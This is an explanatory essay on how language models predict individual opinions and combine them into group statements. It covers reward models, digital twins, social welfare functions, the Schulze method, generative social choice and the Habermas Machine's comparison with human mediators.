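Suppose a model correctly predicts whether a resident supports a proposal for 82% of residents. If 85% of residents support it, guessing "support" for everyone would be more accurate than using the model. A model meant to predict individual views has to beat that guess. It should also beat predictions based on age, sex, education and party, which a council could make without interviewing anybody.

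People don't always give the same answer twice, which also caps how accurate any model can be. Say Chiara favours the lower limit, but gives the opposite answer one time in ten through inattention or a passing mood. Two of her answers would then match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicted the lower limit would be right 90% of the time, and no model could be expected to do better.

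The video group in the trial by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a person's answers vary. Although the video had nothing to do with the policy, 17.4% of the group gave a different rating a few minutes later, and 6.4% switched between for, neutral and against. The figures would probably be higher after a month, when people had forgotten their first answer.

### Learning from six ratings

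A reward model is a language model that returns a number for a text instead of writing more text. Developers normally train one to score how much people in general would like a chatbot's answer. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained theirs to score how much one person would agree with a statement, given a paragraph that person had written. The Habermas Machine later used the same idea.

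The participants, all in the UK, worked in groups of four or five. Each group saw a question, such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?", and each member had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, then wrote candidate statements from three, four or five of those opinions. The software chose two candidates for each number of opinions, so each participant had six statements to rate from 1 to 7 for agreement. Participants rated the quality of the writing separately, and then went through all the statements a second time in a new order.

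Suppose Amina rates six statements 7, 6, 6, 4, 2 and 1. Her ratings make 15 pairs of statements. The researchers removed ties, and for training they also removed pairs whose ratings differed by one point, because this made training faster and the model better. This removes four of Amina's pairs and leaves 11, each showing which of two statements she preferred.

They also removed people whose first and second ratings disagreed too much. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings match perfectly and 0 if they match no better than chance. They used a version that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The cut-off of 0.6 kept 1,028 of the 1,524 people who had supplied training data, or 67%. Two rounds of data collection produced 10,434 usable pairs.

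The reward model is Chinchilla with one extra layer that outputs a number. It reads a question q, one person's opinion o and a statement s, and returns a score r(q, o, s). The researchers trained it with a cross-entropy loss on the pairs. In its usual form, with s⁺ for the statement the person preferred and s⁻ for the other, this is:

loss = −log σ(r(q, o, s⁺) − r(q, o, s⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

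The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the person prefers s⁺. If the model gives Amina's preferred statement 2.0 and the other 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

After training, the model can score a new draft for anybody who has written a paragraph. The full system writes 16 drafts, scores each one for every member of the group, and chooses one by combining the members' scores with a formula called a social welfare function.

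The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same person. If the model added 3 to every score it based on Bram's opinion, the loss would not change. Training therefore teaches the model which drafts Bram prefers, but not whether a 2.0 for him means as much approval as a 2.0 for Amina, or whether he would endorse any of the drafts. Bakker and colleagues assume that scores are comparable between people.

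### How good was it?

On held-out questions, Bakker and colleagues' reward model picked the statement that the person had rated higher more often than any of six simple methods did. They plot its accuracy but don't state the number in their text. The second round of data improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The six methods were easy to beat. One always chose the longer statement, and the other five chose the statement whose wording was closest to the person's opinion. None predicted which statement most people would prefer, and none used demographics. Some statements are better than others regardless of who reads them, so a model that had learned to recognize those could do well in this comparison without knowing anything about Amina. The system as a whole did make some use of what individuals wrote, since people agreed less with the result when the system had left out their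 opinions without telling them.

The filter for consistent raters also makes the method look better than it is. Some of the people it removed were probably clicking at random, and the researchers were right to want them excluded, but others may have had no settled view of the question. A council can't exclude a third of its residents for being inconsistent, and a model trained without such people hasn't been trained to recognise them.

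The researchers had stronger results for the statements themselves. In an experiment with 224 participants, they compared the full system with a prompted version of the same Chinchilla model. Excluding ties, the full system's statements got the higher average group rating 82.0% of the time when the prompt contained only instructions, and 79.9% of the time when it included three worked examples. A version of the system with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on data from the large one, beat the prompted large model about 75% of the time.

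Other participants rated the system's statements alongside the opinions of the rest of their group. On average they preferred the statements 78% of the time. The best-liked statement beat the best-liked opinion 65% of the time, which fell to 59.5% on topics that were absent from training. However, nobody had asked the people who wrote the opinions to look for common ground.

The researchers also tested the fine-tuned writer without the reward model, using a single draft instead of the best of 16. On questions that had divided the group, this version produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 31.9% of cases. Adding the reward model raised that to 40.8%, so predicting preferences helped, but most of the agreement came without it.

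In one of their examples, two of the three people whose opinions the system used thought most speed limits were fine, and the third wanted them lower to cut pollution and deaths. The system generated a statement that the current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel and pollution. The statement included some of the third person's reasons but not their call for lower limits.

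These results are from 2022. The prompted Chinchilla had not been trained to follow instructions, and a current model would write much better drafts from a prompt alone. Tessler and colleagues compared their own fine-tuned Chinchilla system with a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model, and found some evidence that the fine-tuned system was still better. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old too, and because they compared whole systems, the result doesn't show how much the personal predictions contributed.

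### Reward models for individuals since then

Tessler and colleagues kept the reward model, renaming it the "personalised reward model", but changed how the system uses its scores. The Habermas Machine turns each person's scores into a ranking of the drafts, then uses the rankings as votes in a simulated election. Only the order within each person's scores counts, so a 2.0 for Bram no longer has to mean the same as a 2.0 for Amina.

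Reading a paragraph isn't the only way to make a reward model personal. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features (2025)* learns a set of features that are the same for everyone, and then a set of weights for each person:

score = w₁ × feature₁(text) + w₂ × feature₂(text) + …

This resembles the viewpoint terms in Community Notes, except that a program computes the features from the text, so the method can score a statement that nobody has rated yet. A new resident only needs to give enough answers to estimate the weights, even if nobody like them was in the training data. The method clearly beat the alternatives when the people in the training data disagreed more, and otherwise matched them. This makes sense, because if everybody likes the same texts, there is nothing personal to learn.

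A model that ranks texts well may still be bad at guiding how they are written. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment (2025)* tested systems that use a reward model to steer the choice of words while a text is being written. On three datasets, accuracy at ranking finished texts was a poor basis for choosing a reward model for this job. Bakker and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their reward model scores only complete drafts. A developer who steered a single draft to save computing time would face it directly.

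### Digital twins and interviews

In this field, a digital twin is a language model meant to answer as a particular person would. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two policies drawn at random from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. He fine-tuned six models, including LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on some of the choices and had them predict the rest.

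The baseline was a "bundle rule", which predicts that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models predicted individual choices more accurately than this rule. This is good evidence that people don't simply follow their party, but weaker evidence that the models learned individuals' preferences, because some proposals are popular on both sides and a model can learn this from other people's choices. The rule also can't predict choices between two proposals from the same programme.

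Gudiño-Rosero also estimated the preferences of all the participants from a random sample. The estimate was more accurate when a model filled in the missing choices than when it used the sample alone. So predictions can improve a group result even when many individual predictions are wrong, at least for some kinds of error.

Interviews give a model much more information about a person. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 90 Americans about their lives, the minimum wage and whether companies should prefer domestic to foreign job applicants. Another model, GPT-4.1, then read each transcript and predicted the person's support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Its predictions matched the votes that interviewees had cast before the interview 82% of the time on average.

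The 82% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The votes were on a $30 federal minimum wage and on preferring domestic applicants, and the interviewer had asked people about both topics, so in many cases GPT-4.1 probably only had to find the answer in the transcript. Ravi and colleagues also didn't compare the 82% with the score from always guessing the majority answer. If four in five interviewees had opposed a $30 minimum wage, guessing "oppose" every time would have scored 80% on that question. With two questions and 90 people, there were at most 180 predictions, so the margin of error is about six points either way.

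A harder test would be to predict a person's view of a policy that never came up in the interview. Agora constantly makes such predictions, because its users rewrite a policy and see how the predicted support changes, but the 82% doesn't measure how accurate those predictions are.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins (2026)* compares digital twins built to answer survey questions with a tougher baseline, statistical models that start from the average human answer to each question and in some versions add demographics. The statistical models appear to do better. If that holds up, a twin's detailed picture of a person can be less useful than knowing the average answer. This may not apply to a twin given a record of the person discussing the issue, but its developer should have to show that it predicts better than the average does.

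### How individual errors reach the group result

An organiser may not mind if a model misjudges Bram, as long as the total for the town is right. The total will be right only if the model mistakes about as many supporters for opponents as opponents for supporters. Suppose 1,000 residents have a view on the 30 km/h limit, and 450 of them support it. A model recognises 90% of the supporters but only 50% of the opponents, perhaps because the opponents write about the limit politely.

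| | Predicted for | Predicted against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually for | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Actually against | 275 | 275 | 550 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

True support is 45% and predicted support is 68%, so the council would think a comfortable majority supported the plan when most residents oppose it. By coincidence, the model is also right about 68% of individuals (405 + 275). It therefore passes the usual test for predicting individuals, which is to beat the 55% accuracy of guessing the majority view for everyone, even though it gets the majority wrong.

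Mistakes cancel out only if as many go one way as the other. Here the model misclassifies 45 supporters as opponents and 275 opponents as supporters, so it overestimates support by 230 people, or 23 percentage points. Another model could also make 320 mistakes, 160 in each direction, and correctly predict 45% support. Both models would have the same overall accuracy, so a developer needs to report accuracy for supporters and opponents separately.

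If the mistakes about different people are independent, adding more residents reduces the random variation in the predicted figure but leaves it centered on 68% rather than 45%. The standard deviation is about 4 points for 100 residents, 1.3 points for 1,000 and 0.13 points for 100,000.

In practice, a model's mistakes about different people won't be independent. If a hundred canvassers each spoke to ten residents, some of their prejudices would offset others. A single model has the same biases for every resident. If it predicts that couriers oppose speed limits, it will be wrong about every courier who supports them.

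The effect on an average is easy to calculate. If each person's predicted rating has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error over n people is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With ρ = 0, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. Otherwise it never falls below ρσ². Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale. If they are independent, the average is typically off by 0.1 points over 100 people and 0.01 over 10,000. With a correlation of only 0.1, the figures are 0.33 and 0.32, so adding 9,900 people barely reduces the error.

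A council that knew the model's error rates could correct for them. In the example, predicted support would be 50% if nobody supported the plan and 90% if everybody did, so true support is (68 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 45%. To learn those rates, the council has to ask some residents directly and compare their answers with the predictions. But if it asked a random sample of 400 residents, it could estimate support without the model, to within about five percentage points 19 times out of 20.

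The model becomes useful when there are many drafts, because nobody can poll 400 people on each of 16 drafts. But correcting for its errors is also hardest then, since the error rates may differ for each draft. The model might easily identify who opposes a strict limit but wrongly count silence about a vague compromise as consent.

A model that overrates all the drafts equally will still pick the best one, but if it overrates some more than others, it will often pick one of the most overrated. Agora's users had a reason to look for such drafts, because Ravi and colleagues offered students a $50 bonus for the policies with the most predicted support. A phrase that GPT-4.1 wrongly expected the interviewees to like would have counted as much toward the bonus as one they did like. The Habermas Machine guards against this by using predictions only to decide which drafts to show participants, who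 then rank those drafts themselves.

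## How are many people's preferences combined into a statement?

Even if a model could predict perfectly how Amina, Bram and Chiara would rate any draft, the town would still have to decide which one to publish. In most systems, a language model writes many candidate statements, the system predicts how each person would judge each one, and an aggregation rule determines the winner. In the speed-limit example, choosing by highest average and choosing by highest minimum gave different winners from the same ratings, and there is a range of rules between those two.

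### From the average to the minimum

Bakker and colleagues take their rules from welfare economics, where a social welfare function turns one number per person into one number for the whole group. Theirs form a family with a single setting, α. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of n people, a draft's score is:

W_α = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, or utilitarian rule. A higher α gives more weight to low scores, and as α approaches infinity only the lowest score counts. This is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off person as well off as possible. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Polis's cross-group score is also a product.

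Here are two drafts with predicted scores for five people.

| Draft | Predicted agreement | α = 0 (average) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (geometric mean) | α = ∞ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5.0 | 4.66 | 4.19 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 | 4.59 | 4.57 | 4 |

Draft A has the higher average, and draft B has the higher geometric mean and minimum. The winner changes at an α of about 0.6. The five people's opinions don't determine whether 0.5 or 0.7 is the fair value, so someone has to choose α, preferably before seeing which draft it favours.

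### A test that found no difference

Bakker and colleagues expected the choice of method to matter, so they had their system select statements by the average, the geometric mean and the minimum, and asked participants to rate the results. Statements selected by the average did not get the highest average ratings, and those selected by the minimum did not do best with each group's least satisfied member. Only one comparison clearly differed from chance, and it was the opposite of what they expected, since the least satisfied members were happier with the statements selected by the average.

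Their explanation is that drafts with a high average also tend to have a high minimum, so the rules mostly agree. This is plausible for groups as small as five, where one person's rating dropping from 6 to 1 lowers a draft's average by a full point. Everyone also started on the same side for about half of their questions. The rules can only disagree if the 16 drafts include one like A, which pleases four people and repels the fifth.

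Prediction errors may also have played a part. If five people would all give a draft the same rating, and each predicted rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, then the predicted average has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points and the predicted minimum about 0.67. Selecting by the minimum is therefore more affected by noise, and may even produce a draft with a lower actual minimum rating than selecting by the average would.

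I don't expect the null result to carry over to a town. If 900 residents rate a draft 6 and 100 rate it 1, the average is still 5.5, so a draft can score well even though a sizeable minority dislikes it. Using the minimum rating has the opposite problem, because one resident who rates everything 1 makes all the drafts tie.

### What the scores have to mean

Every rule in the family needs scores that are comparable between people, which the reward model's training doesn't guarantee. If the model's scores for Bram were all three points higher, or twice as large, he would still rank the drafts in the same order, but a different draft might win.

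| Rule | Add 3 to all of Bram's scores | Double all of Bram's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Same winner | Winner can change |
| Geometric mean | Winner can change | Same winner |
| Minimum | Winner can change | Winner can change |
| Any rule that uses only rankings | Same winner | Same winner |

The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. In the example, the product of the scores is 1,296 for A and 2,000 for B, so B wins. Adding 3 to every score changes the products to 26,244 for A and 25,088 for B, so A wins.

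If an organiser simply asks a chatbot for the fairest option, the chatbot applies a rule for combining preferences without stating it. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested three models on recommendations for groups, using cases where two rules favoured different options. When no rule was specified, GPT's choices matched the additive rule, which adds up everyone's scores, 95.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for Qwen and 43.9% for Claude. In a second experiment, which presented the preferences differently, GPT's share fell to 55.6%. The models still differed when they were told that the choice of rule was theirs. A town that switched chatbots between two consultations could therefore change the rule it uses to judge fairness without noticing.

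### Voting with predicted rankings

The Habermas Machine uses only the order of each person's scores. It combines the resulting rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that it does this in two stages. In the first, the system ranks 16 drafts for each group member by predicted agreement and keeps the winner, repeating this until it has four winners from 64 drafts. In the second, the members rank those four themselves, and the Schulze method selects the final statement.

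An example with nine residents and three drafts shows how the method works. "Everywhere" sets a 30 km/h limit on all residential streets, "Schools" sets that limit only near schools during school hours, and "Crossings" keeps the limit at 50 km/h but adds pedestrian crossings.

| Residents | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everywhere | Schools | Crossings |
| 3 | Schools | Crossings | Everywhere |
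| 2 | Crossings | Everywhere | Schools |

In head-to-head comparisons, Everywhere beats Schools by 6 votes to 3, Schools beats Crossings by 7 to 2, and Crossings beats Everywhere by 5 to 4. Each draft loses to one of the others, so these results alone don't produce a winner.

The Schulze method compares chains of wins. A chain is as strong as its weakest win, measured by the votes for the winning side. Everywhere beats Schools directly with 6 votes. In the other direction, Schools beats Crossings with 7 and Crossings beats Everywhere with 5, so that chain has strength 5 and Everywhere finishes above Schools. Everywhere also finishes above Crossings, and so wins overall, because its chain through Schools has strength 6 and Crossings' direct win has strength 5. In a three-way cycle like this one, the method in effect ignores the narrowest win.

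Rankings don't record how strongly people feel. With only drafts A and B from the earlier example, four of the five people prefer A, so the Schulze method selects it by 4 votes to 1. The result doesn't reflect that the fifth person detests A and the other four would have been fairly content with B.

### What happens when the model repeats itself

A language model that writes 16 drafts may well produce several that say nearly the same thing, and under many voting rules these near-duplicates affect which draft wins. If the winner is the draft with the most first choices, Everywhere wins with 4 votes. But if the model writes two versions of Everywhere and its supporters split evenly between them, each version gets 2 votes and Schools wins with 3.

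Under other rules, duplicates help. Suppose a draft gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, and Everywhere and Schools tie at 10 points. The model then adds a second version of Everywhere, which everyone ranks just below the original. With one more draft to rank, a first place is worth 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1, and Everywhere beats Schools by 19 to 13. If the model duplicates Schools instead, Schools wins by 19 to 16. The residents' opinions are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on which draft the model reworded.

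The Schulze method prevents this through a property called independence of clones. Drafts are clones if every voter ranks them with no other draft in between. Adding a clone can't turn a losing position into a winning one or the reverse. In the example, a copy of Everywhere or Schools has the same results against the other drafts as the original, so the chains between different positions keep their strength, and Everywhere still wins.

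Chooi and colleagues doubt that this property helps much. It covers only exact clones, and two versions of a draft stop counting as clones if even one voter ranks another draft between them. They also give a case where the property does harm. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority, and voters regard the neutral drafts as interchangeable. If 51 out of 100 voters slightly prefer the insulting draft, it beats every neutral draft by 51 to 49 and wins, because the method is designed to disregard how many interchangeable drafts there are.

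### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues propose a different test for common ground, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group of voters T, out of n voters in total, can block a draft if there is a set of other drafts that:

- every member of T prefers to it, and
- makes up more than 1 − |T|/n of everything the model would write.

The person who detested draft A is one voter in five, so they can block it only if they prefer more than 80% of the drafts to it, which means at least 13 if the model wrote 16. The 49 voters who dislike the insult can block it because they prefer 99% of the drafts to it and need only more than 51%. A draft that no group can block is in the core, and at least one such draft always exists in an ordinary election with a fixed list of drafts.

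Since a model can write endless drafts, the researchers allow a tolerance, ε, which they add to the share that a group needs. They prove that a system can find a draft in this slightly larger core from a sample of drafts and voters. The number of drafts and questions it needs grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many. In simulations with voters played by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes selected drafts that needed a large tolerance, which means that a sizeable group had good grounds to object. The simulations don't establish how often this happens among real people.

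How much the veto helps depends on the range of drafts. If 15 of the 16 call for 30 km/h everywhere in slightly different words, Bram can strike out the worst of them and still get 30 km/h everywhere. Chooi and colleagues accept that the model's range of drafts has to be broadly acceptable to voters, and suggest using a politically moderate model or writing drafts from the viewpoints of randomly drawn voters.

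One way to deal with the shortage of good drafts is to apply the rule while writing the statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a public decision and chooses tokens by the geometric mean or the minimum of people's predicted welfare. The result therefore depends on predictions about unfinished sentences, and preference models that rank finished texts well can still predict these badly.

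### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single statement with a slate, a short list of statements that each express a whole viewpoint. The slate represents viewpoints in proportion to how many people hold them. The paper's proof assumes a model that answers two kinds of question perfectly, and its experiments measure how close a real model comes.

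A discriminative query is a question about how highly person i would rate statement s, written uᵢ(s). A generative query is a request for the statement, out of all possible statements, that maximizes the r-th highest rating in a given group, for a chosen number r. When r = 1, the statement only has to please one person, and when r is the size of the group, the statement is the one whose lowest rating is as high as possible.

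Suppose the process must choose a slate of five statements for 100 people. It searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, and removes the 20 people who rated it highest. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

The resulting slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, it requires an assignment of people to statements, about n/k to each, such that no group G, statement s and rating t meet all of these conditions:

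- G has at least n/k members;
- everyone in G would rate s at t or higher;
- everyone in G rates their assigned statement below t.

So if there is a statement that 20 of the 100 people would all rate 5, the slate must give at least one of them a statement they rate at least 5. All 20 are still present at the start of the first round that removes any of them, so the query could return their statement, whose 20th-highest rating would be at least 5. The query returns a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high, so everyone removed in that round, including at least one of the 20, rates it at least 5.

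The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it protects only one member of a group of 20. It protects more members of larger groups. If 60 people would all rate some statement 5 or higher, at most 19 of them can end up below 5, because any 20 would form a group that the guarantee covers. It does not cover viewpoints held by fewer than 20 people.

Without the balanced assignment, a slate of three statements could pass with one statement for two-thirds of the population and two for the remaining third, as long as everyone liked at least one of them.

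The answers from a town of 10,000 people could not all fit into one prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no efficient process can keep the guarantee if each prompt covers at most an eighth of the people. That worst case involves a huge number of unrelated statements, each pleasing a different small group. If opinions have more structure, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't depend on the population. The sample size grows with the fourth power of k, the number of statements in the slate, so longer slates need much larger samples.

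### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy with GPT-4o. They recruited 100 US residents, matched to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants answered open questions, summarised their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements with reasons, which took a median of 26 minutes. The process then generated five statements from their responses.

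| Statement | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Legal | A health-care decision for a woman and her doctor, without political interference |
| S2 | Legal and accessible to everyone | Essential health care, and control over one's own body |
| S3 | Illegal in most cases | Life is sacred from conception, and people should take responsibility |
| S4 | Legal | A private matter, free from society's judgement |
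| S5 | Not as birth control, but legal if the mother's life is in danger, or early on after rape or incest | Better education can prevent unwanted pregnancies |

Three of the five statements on the slate are almost the same. This is intended, because about 60 of the 100 participants preferred one of the two pro-choice examples. A reader can learn the balance of opinion from the slate only if told that each statement represents a fifth of the participants. The slate had no room for the view that abortion should be allowed in the first trimester and restricted afterwards, which was the favourite example of about eight participants.

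A fresh sample of 100 residents then rated how well each statement captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating, which was 5.31. Of the 100 residents, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

These are high ratings from people who had no part in writing the statements. However, the researchers also gave GPT-4o all 100 sets of answers and simply asked it for five statements. That slate was rated only slightly lower than the one from the more elaborate process, averaging 5.15, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well".

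The two slates differ more in what they cover. The simple prompt produced a statement for a time limit and another for a total ban, both absent from the proportional slate. A legislator looking for possible compromises might find the simple slate more useful. But it reflects the distribution of opinion less accurately, with two broadly pro-choice statements for a population in which about six in ten were pro-choice. The researchers also looked for groups with a claim against each slate. The largest had five members for the proportional slate and nine for the simple one, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. However, the only alternatives they could test against each slate were the statements on the other.

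### How good were the model's answers?

Fish and colleagues tested the discriminative query by hiding one of each participant's five example ratings and having GPT-4o predict it from everything else. Over 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

A model could achieve some of that accuracy by learning which statements are popular. The researchers checked this by comparing two people's ratings of the same statement, where knowing its popularity doesn't help, and accuracy was still 83.3%. This is better evidence that a model can predict individual preferences than Bakker and colleagues had. But abortion is an easy topic for such predictions, because participants had said outright whether it should be legal, and ratings of the two pro-choice examples had a correlation of 0.88,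 so either rating strongly predicts the other. Predicting Bram's view of a school zone from his view of parking would be much harder.

The generative query was harder to get working. GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a given group but poor at working out who belonged in the group, so the researchers used clustering to form the groups. They tested the writing on 1,000 random groups of four. In 61.1% of cases, the generated statement had a higher minimum rating than any of the four statements the members had written themselves, and taking the best of four attempts raised this to 79.0%. For a single attempt, the figure would be 20% if the generated statements were no better than the members' own. But the ratings came from the discriminative query, so if GPT-4o wrongly predicts that people will like a phrase, it could both include the phrase and rate the statement too highly because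 of it.

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the generated slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if the votes on participants' statements revealed no group with a claim against it.

### Word limits and imperfect predictions

The original guarantee holds only if the model's answers are perfect, and it treats a long statement the same as a short one. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) addresses both of these practical weaknesses. It gives each slate of statements a word budget, and a group's share of the words matches its share of the people. With 80 people and 160 words, a group of 20 has a claim to a statement of 40 words.

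They then work out how much of the guarantee survives when the model makes mistakes. Four numbers describe the errors:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- δ is how far ratings of a generated statement may fall below the level requested.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that a generated statement wins.
- μ is the share of the word limit that the model makes good use of.

A group now has a claim only if it is 1/(γμ) times as large as before and its members' ratings are more than 2β + δ points too low. Suppose β is 1, δ is 0, and γ and μ are both 0.8. The group of 20 then has to be 1.56 times as large, or 32 people. If all 32 would rate some 40-word statement 6, the slate only has to give one of them a statement rated 4.

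Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the loss in ratings. Since β is the largest error and GPT-4o's average error in the abortion pilot was already 0.93, a realistic β would make the guarantee very weak. In their simulations, where errors were random, the slates did much better than the worst case.

They also built a working version called PROSE, which needs only unstructured text about each person. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE had the highest average rating on all four datasets, ahead of simple prompts, a clustering method and a version without word limits, although a few of the differences could be due to chance. In Bowling Green it averaged 3.54 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.06 for a single prompt containing everyone's comments.

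All of those ratings came from GPT-4o rather than people, using a different and more expensive prompt than the one inside PROSE. The researchers point out that the two prompts' predictions correlate fairly weakly, which makes the evaluation more independent. The weak correlation also means that at least one of the prompts doesn't predict what people think very well.

### One statement or several?

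The case for a single statement is that a group can act on it. A council has to choose one speed limit for a street, for example, and a list of five viewpoints doesn't settle which. Bakker and colleagues describe consensus as a prerequisite for cooperation. Chooi and colleagues want to reduce polarization by finding points of agreement across political divides, and object that a slate of statements can serve every minority without any one of them expressing common ground.

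Supporters of a slate reply that common ground may not exist. Fish and colleagues avoided a definition that rewards broad agreement with several statements because they expected it to produce vague, inoffensive statements that reveal little about the distribution of opinion. Bakker and colleagues concede part of this, warning that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous or use it to justify a course of action it doesn't support.

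In one of their examples, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban and one wanted smoking banned everywhere. The system produced a statement that supported a ban in public places but not in the home. Two of the opponents strongly agreed with it, the third somewhat agreed, and the person who wanted the ban somewhat disagreed. The average rating was 5.5 out of 7, and the statement fairly described the majority's view. But publishing it as a "consensus" would hide the group's disagreement on the one question they had been asked to discuss.

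A slate leaves the decision to whoever reads it, so an official given five viewpoints can pick the most convenient one and claim public support. A slate also doesn't show which position the other camps could accept, unless everyone rates every statement, as the second sample did in the abortion pilot.

I think the better course for a council is to have residents rate a handful of distinct positions, select one by a rule announced in advance, and publish the others with their ratings. The council would then have a position to act on, and it would be harder to present that position as unanimous. Bram's objection would still be guaranteed a place among five positions only if about a fifth of the residents shared it.

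## Do AI mediators find agreement better than human mediators?

The town could also hire a human mediator to meet with Amina, Bram and Chiara. A good one would get them talking, notice when Bram had gone quiet, earn enough trust that each would admit what they could accept, and write down what they agreed on. The best-known experiment comparing AI and human mediators tested only the writing. People preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human volunteers, though not by much. Researchers have since also used language models in live discussions, with less consistent results.

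### From private opinion to final choice

Participants in the Habermas Machine study never spoke to one another. Tessler and colleagues modelled the system on a caucus mediator, who meets each person privately and then proposes something that everyone might accept. Participants learn what the others think only through the statements the machine writes. Groups usually had five members, and each question took about 15 minutes:

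1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. The machine writes drafts and shows the group those that do best in its simulated elections.
3. Members rate how strongly they agree with each draft and how good its argument is, then rank the drafts. The Schulze method picks a winner from their rankings.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
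5. The machine writes revised drafts from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and members rate and rank these too.
6. Members choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

Suppose the first winning draft calls for 30 km/h near schools. Bram writes that he can't accept this in the evenings, when the schools are empty, and Chiara writes that the draft doesn't mention enforcement. The revised drafts can limit the hours and add a speed camera, and the group then judges whether they are better.

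A group went through three questions in about an hour. Everyone rated their own position on all three questions before the first and after the last, so the researchers could see whether views had changed. The researchers told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements.

### The contest with human volunteers

To compare AI and human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus of up to about half their base pay for statements the group preferred to the AI's. In each of four rounds, the group saw one statement from each mediator, human and AI. In all, 439 people took part.

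Members preferred the machine's statement to the volunteer's 56% of the time. A statistical model that accounts for repeated answers from the same people estimated the machine's share at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the lead is modest. If five members each independently preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, it would win a majority in 61% of rounds.

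The machine's statements also had 36% greater odds of a higher rating on agreement than the volunteers' statements, and 54% greater odds on quality. The machine finished within seconds, while the volunteers needed several minutes.

The volunteers were at a disadvantage. They were ordinary participants with some training, while the machine had learned from the feedback of 2,473 people. The machine could also pick the best of many drafts, while each volunteer submitted a single statement. The volunteers had no critique round. In the main experiments the machine did, and members preferred its revised statement to its first one between 64% and 68% of the time. Revising after critiques therefore seems to improve a statement more than replacing a volunteer with the machine does. Volunteers who could read the group's objections and revise their statements might have done much better, although the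 machine would have improved as well.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the human mediators weren't professionals, and say that the machine's main promise is its speed, fairness and capacity to handle many people, rather than "superhuman" mediation. A professional might write better statements than the volunteers did, but much of a professional's skill lies in questioning people and managing a conversation, which the experiment didn't allow. The machine was also built on Chinchilla, an old model, and a system built on a current one might outperform the volunteers by more.

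### Clearer, but not clearly fairer

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the volunteers'. Length affected how people ranked and rated statements, so it could explain some of the machine's lead. After adjusting for length, Tessler and colleagues still found that people agreed more with the machine's statements.

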